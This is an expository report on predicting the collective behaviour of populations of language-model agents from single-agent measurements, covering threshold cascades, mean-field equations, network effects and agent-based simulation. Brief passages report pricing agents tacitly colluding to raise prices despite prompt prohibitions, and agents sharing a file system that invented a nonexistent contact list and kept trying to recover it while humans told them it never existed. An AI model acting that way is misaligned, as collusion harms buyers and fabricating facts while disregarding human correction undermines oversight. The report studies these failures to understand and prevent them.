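# Separating agent behaviour from system dynamics in populations of interacting AI agents

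## Agents, structure and outcomes: what has to be separated

When many AI agents act in the same market, on the same platform or under the same norms, the result depends on how each agent behaves and on how the arrangement lets them affect one another. Social scientists and statistical physicists have long studied how to get from the behaviour of the members to the behaviour of the whole, which they call the micro-to-macro problem. The problem now also applies to agents built on large language models (programs trained on text to produce text). Baumann and Starnini (2026) observe in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that such agents already shop, search for information and post on social media on people's behalf. If prices go wrong in a market full of these agents, somebody has to decide whether to fix the agents or the market, which require very different repairs.

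### A marketplace of shopping agents

In an online marketplace, ten thousand households might each use a program to buy their groceries. Each program is an *agent*, an AI system that observes part of a shared environment and chooses actions in it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. A language model plans a step, acts through the tools its surrounding software provides, observes the result, and plans again. A shopping agent might read the coffee listings, compare prices and ratings, find a note in its memory that the last bag was stale, and then buy or wait.

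An agent's *response function* is the probability of each action it may take, given what it sees and remembers. For example, an agent might buy a coffee 70% of the time at $12 and 30% of the time at $14. Researchers mostly have to estimate these probabilities for human shoppers from records of past behaviour, but with a language model they can repeat the same situation many times and count the answers. Baumann and Starnini did this for agents deciding whether to share a post. They told the model how many of the accounts it followed had already shared the post, and asked each version of the question 200 times.

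The *interaction structure* consists of the rules, network, information flows and shared resources that connect the agents. On the marketplace, this means the algorithm that ranks the listings, the fees, the stock in the warehouse, and whether one household's agent can see what the others bought. The *outcome* is the system-level quantity to be explained, such as the average price of coffee in March or the largest seller's share of sales. Analysts should choose the outcome early, because the marketplace may be easy to analyse for one outcome and hopeless for another.

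Purchases also change the marketplace. When a coffee sells well, it climbs the best-seller list, which makes later agents more likely to buy it. This is called *feedback*, because actions change the system, which then affects later actions. Feedback makes agent behaviour hard to separate from system dynamics mainly when it acts quickly compared with how fast the agents' own habits change.

A system is *separable* if an analyst can work out its outcome from the agents' response functions and the interaction structure after studying each on its own. The outcome need not resemble the agents or their average.

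### Two nearly identical crowds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the classic example of how little an outcome may resemble the people who produce it. A hundred people are in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

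If a person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51.

The general calculation is short. Let $r(t)$ be the share of the crowd rioting at step $t$, and $F(x)$ the share whose threshold is $x$ or less. Then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t)),$$

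and the riot stops growing at the first level where $F(r) = r$. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for a complete cascade in a group of $N$: at every level $L$ from 0 to $N-1$, the number of people with thresholds of $L$ or less must be greater than $L$. The altered crowd fails at $L = 1$, where only the instigator qualifies.

In the terms used for the marketplace, each threshold is a response function (the probability of rioting is 0 below it and 1 at or above it), the interaction structure is that everyone watches everyone, and the outcome is the final number of rioters. These three parts are perfectly separable and anyone can calculate the outcome by hand, yet almost identical populations end at opposite extremes. A reporter would surely describe a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in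 the other, and would be wrong about both. Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Similarly, an observer who sees every shopping agent buy the same brand learns very little about how much any of them favoured it.

Granovetter found the same effect with less neatly arranged thresholds. He gave a hundred people thresholds from a bell curve with a mean of 25 and varied only its standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters grew slowly to around six. Just above that value, it jumped to nearly a hundred.

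Social structure can affect the outcome as much as thresholds do. Suppose someone will join a riot once half the crowd is rioting, and 48 of 100 people are. If this person knows 20 people there, 15 of them already rioting, and gives friends double weight, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Granovetter's team simulated many random patterns of friendship. In the crowd where everyone had rioted, the most common result for most settings was now a single rioter. The crowd that had stopped at one rioter changed little, rarely getting past five or ten. The network's effect therefore depended on the thresholds of the people in it, which makes it hard to assign fixed percentages of the outcome to agents and structure.

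Simulations by Macy and Evtushenko give some reason to expect less of this brittleness in a population of language models. They replaced the sharp thresholds with probabilities, so that people strayed from their own rule about 3 percent of the time on average, and drew groups of 100 from the bell curve at its critical spread. With sharp thresholds, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the added noise, all of them reached everyone within about 25 steps, though the noise helped far less in groups of ten. Language-model agents also respond with probabilities, so a large population of them could be easier to predict than the two crowds suggest. But the simulated people made their mistakes independently. Ten thousand shopping agents running on one model may well make the same mistake at the same time, and then the noise would not average out.

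### Weak and strong emergence

People often call outcomes like the hundred-person riot *emergent*, meaning that the group shows a pattern that no member shows alone. Philosophers have stricter senses of the word, and two of them matter here because they have very different implications.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the system's parts, together with outside conditions, but only by simulation. Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. The rule determines everything that happens on the grid, but for one starting pattern of five cells, Bedau knew no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to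 run the game.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) reserves the term "strong emergence" for high-level facts that nobody could deduce from the low-level facts even in principle, and finds exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau thinks science has no use for the notion.

Analysing markets or cascades doesn't require settling that dispute, because the methods need only the weak kind. Since software agents run on computers, one could in principle replay a whole episode and get the same price, given the same models, prompts, rules, random draws and external inputs. The practical difficulty is that there may be no way to work out the price without running the replay.

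Definitions of weak emergence also differ. Chalmers calls a high-level pattern weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles. Bedau's definition depends on whether the pattern can be derived without simulation, regardless of whether it surprises anyone. This is more useful to an analyst because it identifies where formulas are no longer enough. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the resulting state must also be compressible, meaning that a description of it can be shorter than a list of all its parts. That seems right, since otherwise patternless noise could count as emergent.

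Writing on AI risk tends not to distinguish these senses. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that arises through the interaction of single components and can't be deduced or explained from them. If "single components" means the agents without their interaction structure, Granovetter's riot fits the definition, and it can be explained once that structure is included. If the definition means that the outcome can't be derived even from the agents and structure together, it describes strong emergence, and examples such as herding among trading agents give no reason to believe that strong emergence occurs.

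In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau points out that where parts react to their neighbours, knowing how a part behaves in isolation does not reveal how it behaves in every context. This warning also applies to measuring agents. A shopping agent tested in an empty marketplace may act quite differently once it can see a best-seller list. That alone doesn't make the agent's behaviour inseparable from the marketplace's dynamics. The tester may only have measured the wrong part of the agent's response function.

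### Prediction, control and explanation

Arguments over whether "the agents" or "the system" produced an outcome often mix up three questions:

- Can someone predict the outcome from agents studied alone, given the structure?
- Which level would have to change in order to alter the outcome?
- Which level explains it?

The online summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) describes two sellers who each have a pricing agent. Nobody has told the agents to collude. One raises its price by a dollar, and the other independently does the same. Each observes that its rival matches increases instead of undercutting them, and plans to keep raising its price.

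An analyst who had measured how each agent reacts to a rival's price might well have predicted the climb in prices, but that would not settle what to do about it. The sellers could instruct their agents not to collude, or the marketplace could hide rivals' prices or impose penalties. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which prohibitions in the prompt could fail to stop collusion when incentives favoured it, while outside enforcement during operation reduced it. A remedy's success also does not identify the cause, just as it would be odd to conclude, after a speed bump slowed traffic on a street, that people had been speeding because the street had no bump.

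The question about explanation has the longest history. Max Weber held that social phenomena must be explained through the actions of individuals, a doctrine called methodological individualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* recounts how Friedrich Hayek defended it using the price of wheat. Someone may notice that the price moves with the date of the first frost, but will not understand why without considering buyers and sellers. The frost cuts the harvest, so sellers compete less and buyers compete more. J.W.N. Watkins later contrasted such "rock-bottom" explanations with "half-way" ones that link one aggregate to another, such as inflation to unemployment, and conceded that the latter can be true. Lars Udehn concluded that being able to explain something through individuals does not show that one must. Pierucci and colleagues take a middle position,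 in which the mechanism operates through local interactions but rules and networks also count as causes in their own right.

In practice, much of this dispute goes away once the question is specific enough. One person explains why one of Granovetter's crowds rioted and the other did not. One person could matter that much because everyone was watching how many others had already joined. Both explanations are correct, but the first concerns an individual and the second concerns how the crowd interacts.

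### Why the problem is pressing for AI

Most work on the safety of AI agents has examined them one at a time. The Australian department assumes that a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) had already stated formally that every agent can satisfy its own specification while the joint system violates the one its designer intended. In one of its examples, two simulated agents learn separately to reach targets on opposite sides of a narrow passage. Neither task is hard alone, but problems arise when both agents have to use the passage.

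The department also describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list that had never existed and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The remaining agents each inferred, fairly reasonably given the file, that a real list had recently been corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover it, even though humans kept telling them that there had never been one.

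The department concludes from cases like this that nobody can identify multi-agent failures by examining individual agents. This is a fair criticism of ordinary safety tests, which rarely show an agent what its peers would do, but it is too strong as a general claim. Baumann and Starnini were able to predict how posts spread through simulated networks by measuring single agents, provided that the measurements included each agent's social surroundings. How often this can work outside such simulations remains an open question. It matters because testing one agent thoroughly takes far fewer resources than running a whole population.

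In its call for research proposals, *The Science of Agent Networks*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks how the properties of individual agents shape population-level outcomes and how network structure leads to failures. It warns that safeguards on individual agents may miss system-level risks, and it seeks models that predict how collective behaviour varies with population size, diversity and network shape. It also criticises several existing definitions of collective agency for requiring infeasibly many observations or relying on abstractions that are hard to apply.

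An analyst studying a real population would do best to start with a single agent, measuring how it responds and then calculating what many such agents should do together, or simulating it where no formula works. Both steps assume that the agents and the system change slowly enough to be studied separately, so the analyst needs to check how fast they affect each other before trusting the answer. Next come experiments that change only the agents or only the rules, which show which changes affect the outcome. After that, it makes sense to divide a particular outcome among its causes and to test whether the whole has properties that its parts lack. The procedure can then be applied to markets, platforms and norms, each of which makes a different part of it difficult.

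## Measuring single agents and computing what they should do together

To predict a population's behaviour from that of its members, an analyst lists everything an agent can see when it decides, presents each possible situation to a single agent many times, and turns the counts of its decisions into a response function. The analyst then computes what a population with that response function would do, given who can see whom. The computation is usually the easy part. When such predictions fail, it is usually because the analyst left something off the list.

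### Measuring the response

Suppose a shopping agent buys the $12 coffee in 140 of 200 identical trials, each a fresh conversation with the same settings. The estimated probability is 0.70, and its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}},$$

where $f$ is the probability of buying and $n$ the number of trials. That comes to 0.032 here. The error is largest for an agent that buys exactly half the time, and 200 trials keep it to about 0.035 at worst. Halving it takes 800 trials.

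An analyst can sometimes skip the trials, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and outsiders can read those probabilities for some models. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told an agent that some number of its ten peers, from none to all, had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then compared the model's scores for the words ADOPT and DECLINE. This eliminates sampling error, but it works only if the answer comes at a known place in the output. If a model reasons at length before it answers, the reasoning differs from run to run, and the analyst has to go back to counting answers over repeated trials.

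Their results also give an idea of how many variables there can be. Agents had even odds of adopting a plausible claim when three expert peers endorsed it, but it took more than nine peers if they were unreliable. Agents with a sceptical enough persona never adopted the claim, whatever their peers thought.

The way agents' surroundings are described to them can also change how the group behaves. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. Each agent read where the others stood relative to it and chose to move forward, stay put or move back. Some populations received the positions as six summary numbers, others as a histogram with 24 bins. Populations running on GPT-5.4-mini bunched together in all 12 runs with the summary and in none with a histogram. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the result was reversed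 at the larger of two step sizes, with bunching in every histogram run and in none of the summary runs.

The researchers then held 48 of these states fixed and gave GPT the same six numbers in different forms. Adding irrelevant text moved an average of 41 percent of the probability from one action to another, compared with 7 percent when they repeated the measurement with an identical prompt. So an analyst who paraphrases or tidies the deployed prompt may measure behaviour that differs from the deployed agent's.

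### When every agent sees every other

An analyst can use a response function to predict the population's behaviour in two ways. A *Monte Carlo* simulation replaces each call to the language model with a random draw. If the measured probability of buying is 0.7, the simulated agent buys in 70 percent of draws. This takes very little computation, so the analyst can simulate the population thousands of times. *Mean-field theory* replaces an agent's many individual partners with their average behaviour, which often allows one equation to describe the whole population.

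The equation is simplest when every agent sees every other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine language models and a hundred pairs of opposing opinions. An agent learned which opinion each of the others currently supported and then declared its own, with no memory of earlier rounds. Let $m$ be the lead of opinion A over opinion B as a share of the group, so that $m=1$ means everyone supports A and $m=-1$ means everyone supports B. For almost every model and opinion pair, the probability of choosing A followed the same S-shaped curve:

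$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ how much they favour A anyway.

In a large group the luck of individual draws averages out, and the group comes to rest only at a lead that reproduces itself. Agents who see a lead of $m$ must respond in a way that produces a lead of $m$:

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)].$$

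This is a *self-consistency equation* because the unknown appears on both sides. One solves it by guessing a lead, computing the right-hand side, feeding the result back in and repeating until the number stops changing.

With $\beta = 2$ and a slight preference for A of $h = 0.1$, the process can end with a lead of about 0.97 for A or about 0.93 for B. A group that starts out heavily in favour of B stays there, even though every member leans slightly towards A. The B solution disappears when the preference rises above about 0.27, so at $h = 0.4$ every group ends up supporting A.

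De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary with 20 opinion pairs for each model. For each pair, they started ten groups with 95 percent of the agents holding the opinion that the agents disfavoured. Groups mostly stayed with that opinion when the pair was inside the predicted region, and returned to the favoured one when it was outside. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the pairs were inside the region. The same approach has worked for groups that settle on conventions.

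### Cascades on a network

On a social platform, an agent sees only the accounts it follows, and some agents follow far more accounts than others. Baumann and Starnini's study of post-sharing, introduced in the previous section, is the most careful test so far of whether the method still works under these conditions.

Baumann and Starnini had Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, play a social media user who tries to maximise engagement and must answer yes or no to sharing a post. They used four posts, stating that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

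They placed 1,000 such agents on each of three kinds of network. Two were random networks, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. The third was a Barabási–Albert network, which grows by adding agents that tend to link to those that already have many contacts. Most of its agents have three to five contacts, but a few have more than a hundred.

Each cascade began with a randomly chosen set of agents, the *seeds*, who had already shared the post. Each time one of its contacts shared the post, an agent that had not yet shared it decided whether to do so. Agents could not undo a share. Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades with live model calls at each of 12 seed fractions (nine in one case) for every post and network.

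The separate measurements of single agents covered 147 different numbers of contacts between 1 and 155 and, for each, every possible number of contacts sharing the post. With 200 queries for each combination, this took about two million queries per post.

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When an agent saw 20 of its 100 contacts share a post, the same fraction, it shared the post between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts needed about 30 percent of them to share before sharing became more likely than not, while agents with 152 contacts needed about 10 percent. These results don't fit classic threshold models, which assume that people respond either to a fixed fraction of their contacts or to a fixed number. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) had already reported that majority-following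 depends on group size as well as on the model.

The choice of post affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts shared, the agent shared the gun post 82 percent of the time and each of the other posts at most 23 percent of the time.

#### Repeated exposure

The measured probability, $f(m,k)$, describes a single decision by an agent with $k$ contacts, $m$ of whom have shared. But an agent gets a new chance with every additional sharer. By the time $m$ contacts have shared, it has faced $m$ decisions, and it remains a non-sharer only if it declined every time. The probability that it has shared by then is

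$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\left[1 - f(j,k)\right].$$

For example, suppose the chance of sharing is 0.1 when one contact has shared and 0.3 when two have. The agent declines both times with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, so it has shared with probability 0.37. We can multiply the probabilities because these agents don't remember having declined.

This is mathematically the same as Granovetter's crowd. Each agent behaves as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at random before the cascade began, where $F(m,k)$ is the chance that the threshold is $m$ or lower. The order in which the contacts share therefore does not affect who ends up sharing.

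#### The equation for the whole network

Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. There are two ways this can happen. The agent at the end of the link may have been a seed, or enough of its other contacts may have shared to bring it in. In symbols,

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_k w_k\, A(k,q),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the fraction of seeds and $w_k$ is the share of links that lead to an agent with $k$ contacts. $A(k,q)$ is the probability that such an agent has joined in, given that each of its other $k-1$ contacts has shared with probability $q$:

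$$A(k,q) = \sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k).$$

The binomial terms give the chance that exactly $m$ of those contacts have shared, and $F$ gives the chance that $m$ is enough. Since $q$ again appears on both sides, we start from $q=0$ and repeatedly substitute each result back into the equation. This leads to the smallest solution, which is where a cascade growing from its seeds would stop.

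In an example network, every agent has three contacts and shares a post with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when one, two or three of them have shared it. With 10 percent of agents as seeds, $q$ settles at about 0.125. Averaging over all three contacts of each agent then gives a cascade of about 14 percent of agents, so the post barely spreads beyond its seeds.

Larger seeds make larger cascades, usually smoothly at first. On well-connected networks there then comes a seed fraction at which the small solution vanishes and the cascade jumps to most of the population. This is the *tipping point*, and it is also where the prediction is most fragile. If one extra link to a sharer leads on average to $g$ further links to sharers, those lead to $g^2$ more, and so on. A small error in the response therefore grows by a factor of

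$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}.$$

The error doubles at $g = 0.5$, grows tenfold at $g = 0.9$, and grows without limit as $g$ approaches 1, the tipping point. Unfortunately, people often want to know whether a post will take off at all, which is hardest to predict near that point. An analyst whose population sits near a tipping point should spend extra queries on the situations that the cascade passes through there, or report that the post may or may not take off.

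#### How well the predictions did

The random-draw simulations and the equation both closely matched the live cascades on all three networks, including their tipping points. Both correctly identified the gun post as the exception on the sparsest network, where it jumped from a seed of about 1.6 percent to 73 percent of the population while the other three posts grew gradually.

The post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier in the live populations than predicted from its measured response, and so did one of the migration posts, by a smaller margin. This is a bit odd, because the measurement included everything the live agents saw. One possible explanation is sampling error in the measured probabilities, which a cascade near its tipping point would magnify.

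### Measuring the wrong situation

Baumann and Starnini also tried several measurements that took less computation and ignored how many contacts an agent has. In the simplest version, they averaged the measured curves over every number of contacts that occurs in the network. They then gave every agent this average curve, which depends on the fraction of the agent's contacts that are sharing.

On the Barabási–Albert network, the predicted cascade size was off by an average of 17 to 38 percent of the population, depending on the post, across seed fractions from 0.5 to 30 percent. The averaged curve predicted that seeds of 1 percent or less would set off the entire network, whereas the tipping points in the full measurement were between 4 and 13 percent.

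The average gives each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents have that number. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11 percent of this network but account for 94 percent of the weight in the average. They also need a smaller fraction of their contacts to share. In effect, the calculation treated all thousand agents, most of which have few contacts, as if they behaved like the highly connected ones.

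The obvious fix is to weight the average by how many agents have each number of contacts, or by how many links lead to them. Another option is to measure one agent in a single large group and use its response for every agent, as earlier studies of well-mixed populations did. The table gives the resulting errors on the Barabási–Albert network, calculated with mean-field theory. These are slightly lower than the errors from random draws.

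| Post | Plain average | Weighted by agents | Weighted by links | Large group, using the fraction sharing | Large group, using the number sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 0.190 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.190 | 0.653 |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.363 | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.402 | 0.444 |
| Defund the police | 0.296 | 0.110 | 0.109 | 0.296 | 0.551 |
| Right to own a gun | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.698 |

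Weighting helps here for three of the four posts, but across all twelve combinations of post and network, both kinds of weighting made the prediction worse in three. The large-group response predicted too much spread when it was applied as the fraction of contacts who had shared, with the post taking off in every network from even the smallest seed. When it was applied as the number of sharers, it wrongly predicted almost no spread, because an agent with four contacts can never see the dozen or more sharers needed to get a member of a large group to share.

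One might still hope to keep the cheap measurement and multiply its answer by some correction factor for the network. Baumann and Starnini showed why that doesn't work. To a first approximation, the error in the final size is

$$\Delta\rho = \sum_{m,k} W(m,k)\,\delta F(m,k),$$

where $\delta F$ is the difference between the full response and the averaged one in each situation, and $W$ is a weight that is large for situations the cascade often passes through. Two posts can have equally large differences overall, but in different situations, and only the ones that the cascade visits matter. On the same network, the error per unit of difference varied between posts by a factor of about two.

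The direction of the error can also change. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the averaged curve put an agent's chance of sharing at 45 percent instead of 82 percent when one of its three contacts was sharing. It failed to predict the cascade at all, underestimating its size by up to half the population. A factor that scaled down the other three predictions would have made this one worse.

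The error disappears when all agents have the same number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini started from such a network, with seven contacts each, and moved links step by step towards already popular agents. The error rose from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30. The shortcut is therefore fine for a committee but risky for a platform with influencers, who have many more contacts than other agents. How a platform displays popularity also matters. If a marketplace replaces "20 of 100 households bought this" with "20% of households bought this", it changes what its agents respond to, so their behaviour should be measured again.

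### What a gap between prediction and simulation reveals

Baumann and Starnini's predictions were partly guaranteed to succeed. Each decision in their live population depended only on the post, the number of contacts and how many of those contacts were sharing it, and they had measured the response to all three. As they acknowledge, drawing at random with the right probability is then statistically equivalent to calling the model. The study is convincing because the predictions failed badly when a single variable was missing.

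The guarantee also shows how far the study's setup is from deployed agents. The study used one small model, one prompt and four posts. Its agents had no memory, knew nothing about who had shared the post and could answer only yes or no. Its networks were artificial, with few groups of mutual contacts. The way its agents responded stayed fixed throughout, whereas some agents' behaviour drifts over time.

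For richer agents, an analyst can learn from disagreements between three results for the same population: the mean-field answer, the random-draw simulation on the actual network, and a full simulation with live agents. If the mean-field answer and the random-draw simulation disagree, the population may be too small for averages, or the agents may depend on one another in ways that averaging ignores. The measured response can't be the cause, since both methods use it. If the random-draw and live-agent simulations disagree, the response function probably lacks something, such as a variable in the prompt or the agent's memory. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such things one at a time until the two simulations agree. The simplest description that makes them agree is all one needs to know about an agent to predict the outcome being compared.

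#### Dependence between agents

Averaging over partners can mislead. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents on networks with the same average number of contacts. In some networks an agent's contacts were mostly linked to one another, and in others the links were close to random. A borderline claim reached 67 percent of agents on average in the close-knit networks and 43 percent in the near-random ones. A calculation that uses only the number of contacts each agent has would give nearly the same answer for both. Simulating random draws on the actual network avoids this problem.

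Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) devised a way to detect such dependence in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Their agents, which followed measured responses, met in pairs and tried to say the same word. For one pair of words (young and old), populations based on a Llama model never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but agreed in every run when each agent had four fixed partners. When the researchers reshuffled each agent's four partners before every meeting, the populations never agreed. The agents and the number of contacts hadn't changed, so the agreement must have come from fixed partners adapting to each other over repeated meetings. An analyst who finds an unexplained gap can run the same test with little effort.

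#### Agents that exchange arguments

Real agents mostly send each other text. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, each with its own persona. The agents exchanged short written arguments with friendly and unfriendly contacts for eight rounds. El and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts an agent's next opinion from its persona, the question and its contacts' current opinions, without using the content of the arguments.

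The formula scored 75 to 86 when predicting the next round from the current one, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. Its score fell to between 61 and 77 when it predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone. A mean-field version that ignored the network did worse, mostly scoring in the 50s and 60s over all eight rounds.

That result is respectable for a formula that doesn't use the content of messages. But it is weaker evidence for separability than it looks, because El and colleagues estimated the formula from agents already interacting in groups and did not show that measuring agents alone would have been enough. Rerunning a group with the same personas and network also often gave a different kind of outcome, which limits how well any method could predict a single run. The formula was much better at predicting how common each kind of outcome was, with an average error of 3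 to 5 percentage points.

The drop from one round to eight is a general problem, since each wrong prediction becomes part of the input to the next. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, uses a standard inequality to show how little accuracy about individuals guarantees about groups:

$$|\text{error in the expected outcome}| \le R\sqrt{D/2}.$$

$R$ is the range of possible outcomes. $D$ is the sum of the prediction errors over every agent and round, plus a term for dependence between agents' simultaneous choices. Each error is measured as relative entropy, a standard distance between probabilities. Suppose the dependence term is zero and 32 agents each make eight decisions, and the model predicts a probability of 50 percent for each decision when the true probability is 52 percent. Each decision then adds about 0.0008 to $D$, for a total of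 roughly 0.2. The inequality guarantees only that the predicted share of agents holding an opinion is within 32 percentage points of the truth. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but knowing by how much requires checking the group itself.

Itkin reanalysed 9,455 of El and colleagues' groups to see which information improves predictions. Knowing the contacts' opinions improved predictions of individuals in all 16 settings. It also improved group forecasts on new questions overall, though less reliably. Itkin then ran new experiments to test whether adding agents' past opinions also helped. Early tests gave opposite results for two models, and a later test on 24 new statements didn't confirm this difference for forecasts made from the start. Variables that help predict an agent's next move are good candidates for the list, but an analyst still has to check whether they improve the forecast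 of the outcome.

#### Populations that mix models

Many real populations will run on several models. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents classify the same texts. When two agents disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation, then decided again. On its own, Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95 percent of the texts in a sarcasm test. Yet it was also the most easily persuaded model, with an average shift of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

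Laustsen and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of interacting models "cannot be inferred from their individual properties". This is true of properties measured in isolation, such as consistency. But their experiment measured how one agent responds to a message from another, which is a response function with the sender as a variable. Including the sender means measuring more cases, up to 49 combinations of listener and speaker for seven models. Fewer may be enough, because the shifts depended more on the listener than on the speaker.

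Some evidence suggests that this can work. El and colleagues applied their formula to groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it predicted the behaviour of these groups about as well as that of single-model groups. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, mixed agents with humans. They found that five language models needed less social encouragement than people did to adopt something new, and their simulations predicted that even a modest share of such agents would increase total adoption. However, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the stronger model's preferred word takes over in mixed groups, and leaves open whether the trait responsible for this can be measured outside the group.

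#### Memory and the cost of measuring everything

Memory is the hardest item on the list because it multiplies the number of situations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that remembered their last five meetings. In each meeting, the agent and its partner each said one of two words, so there were four possible outcomes. Including the shorter memories from early in the game, there are 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues read the model's probabilities of saying each word for each memory, and populations simulated from these probabilities behaved much like populations of live agents.

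So the method can in principle handle agents with memory. But each additional meeting they remember roughly quadruples the list, and agents that remembered ten meetings would need about 1.4 million entries. The work of covering every possible number of contacts also grows quickly, with the square of the largest number.

Regularities in an agent's responses can make much of this measurement unnecessary. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured all 27 combinations of three claims, three kinds of source and three personas. A formula that added a separate effect for each claim, source and persona explained 92 percent of the variation in how many endorsing peers an agent needed. The figure fell to 80 percent with a second model, so the saving depends on the model. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) proposes collecting a few hundred to a few thousand real decisions, fitting a *surrogate* (a simple statistical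 model that stands in for the agent and takes little compute to run) and checking its group-level results against live agents. Researchers need to check case by case whether responses are regular enough for this. For example, a shopping agent that keeps free-form notes on every coffee purchase has no finite set of possible memories to measure.

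## Simulating the population when no formula will do

When an agent's memory is too varied to measure situation by situation, an analyst can still put many copies of the agent in a simulated environment and see what they do. Social scientists call this *agent-based modelling*. Thomas Schelling built one of the first of these models around 1971, using coins and graph paper to study how neighbourhoods segregate. A modern version might put a thousand shopping agents in a simulated marketplace.

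### Building and running a model

The analyst decides how each agent chooses its actions, then builds the environment: the stock, the prices, the best-seller list and the rules that change them after each purchase. The program shows the agents their part of the marketplace, collects their actions, updates the marketplace and repeats.

The order in which agents act can greatly change a simulation's results. In the El Farol problem, people enjoy a bar unless it is crowded. Suppose each of 20 agents goes in if fewer than 12 agents are inside and leaves if 12 or more are. If they all move at once, the bar fills with 20 agents, empties, and fills again, forever. If they move one at a time, attendance climbs to 12 and then hovers between 11 and 12. The schedule alone causes the swings. They would be an artefact in a model of agents that check the bar at different moments, but realistic for shopping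 agents that all act when a marketplace posts its hourly prices.

A *random seed* is a number that fixes the program's random draws, so the analyst can repeat a run or change one thing while keeping the same draws. It often can't fix the answers of a language model that another company hosts. Runs with different seeds show how much the outcome varies by chance. If the average price of coffee has a standard deviation of 40 cents between runs, the mean of 16 runs has a standard error of $40/\sqrt{16} = 10$ cents. When runs end at opposite extremes, as Granovetter's two crowds did, the mean describes none of them, and the analyst should report the full distribution of outcomes.

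Finally, a *parameter sweep* repeats the simulation runs with different parameter values. The amount of computation grows quickly, since five parameters with four values each give 1,024 combinations. With 30 runs of each combination, and a thousand agents each making a hundred decisions per run, the sweep needs about 3 billion decisions.

### Four kinds of agent

That number is manageable for agents that follow a line of code, but far beyond most budgets if every decision requires a call to a language model. Analysts can choose between four kinds of agent: fixed rules, live language models, the surrogates described earlier, and learned policies, which a computer develops by trial and error to maximise a reward.

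| Agent | Cost | Realism | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing | Limited to behaviour the modeller thought of | Anyone can read the rules |
| Learned policies | Long training, then cheap to run | Good if the reward resembles what real agents pursue | Poor, since the behaviour sits in a trained network |
| Surrogates | Hundreds or thousands of real decisions to fit, then almost nothing | Good in situations like those measured | The formula is readable, but the model it imitates is not |
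| Live language models | At least one model call per decision | Best, if models and prompts match the deployed ones | Messages are readable, but the causes of decisions mostly are not |

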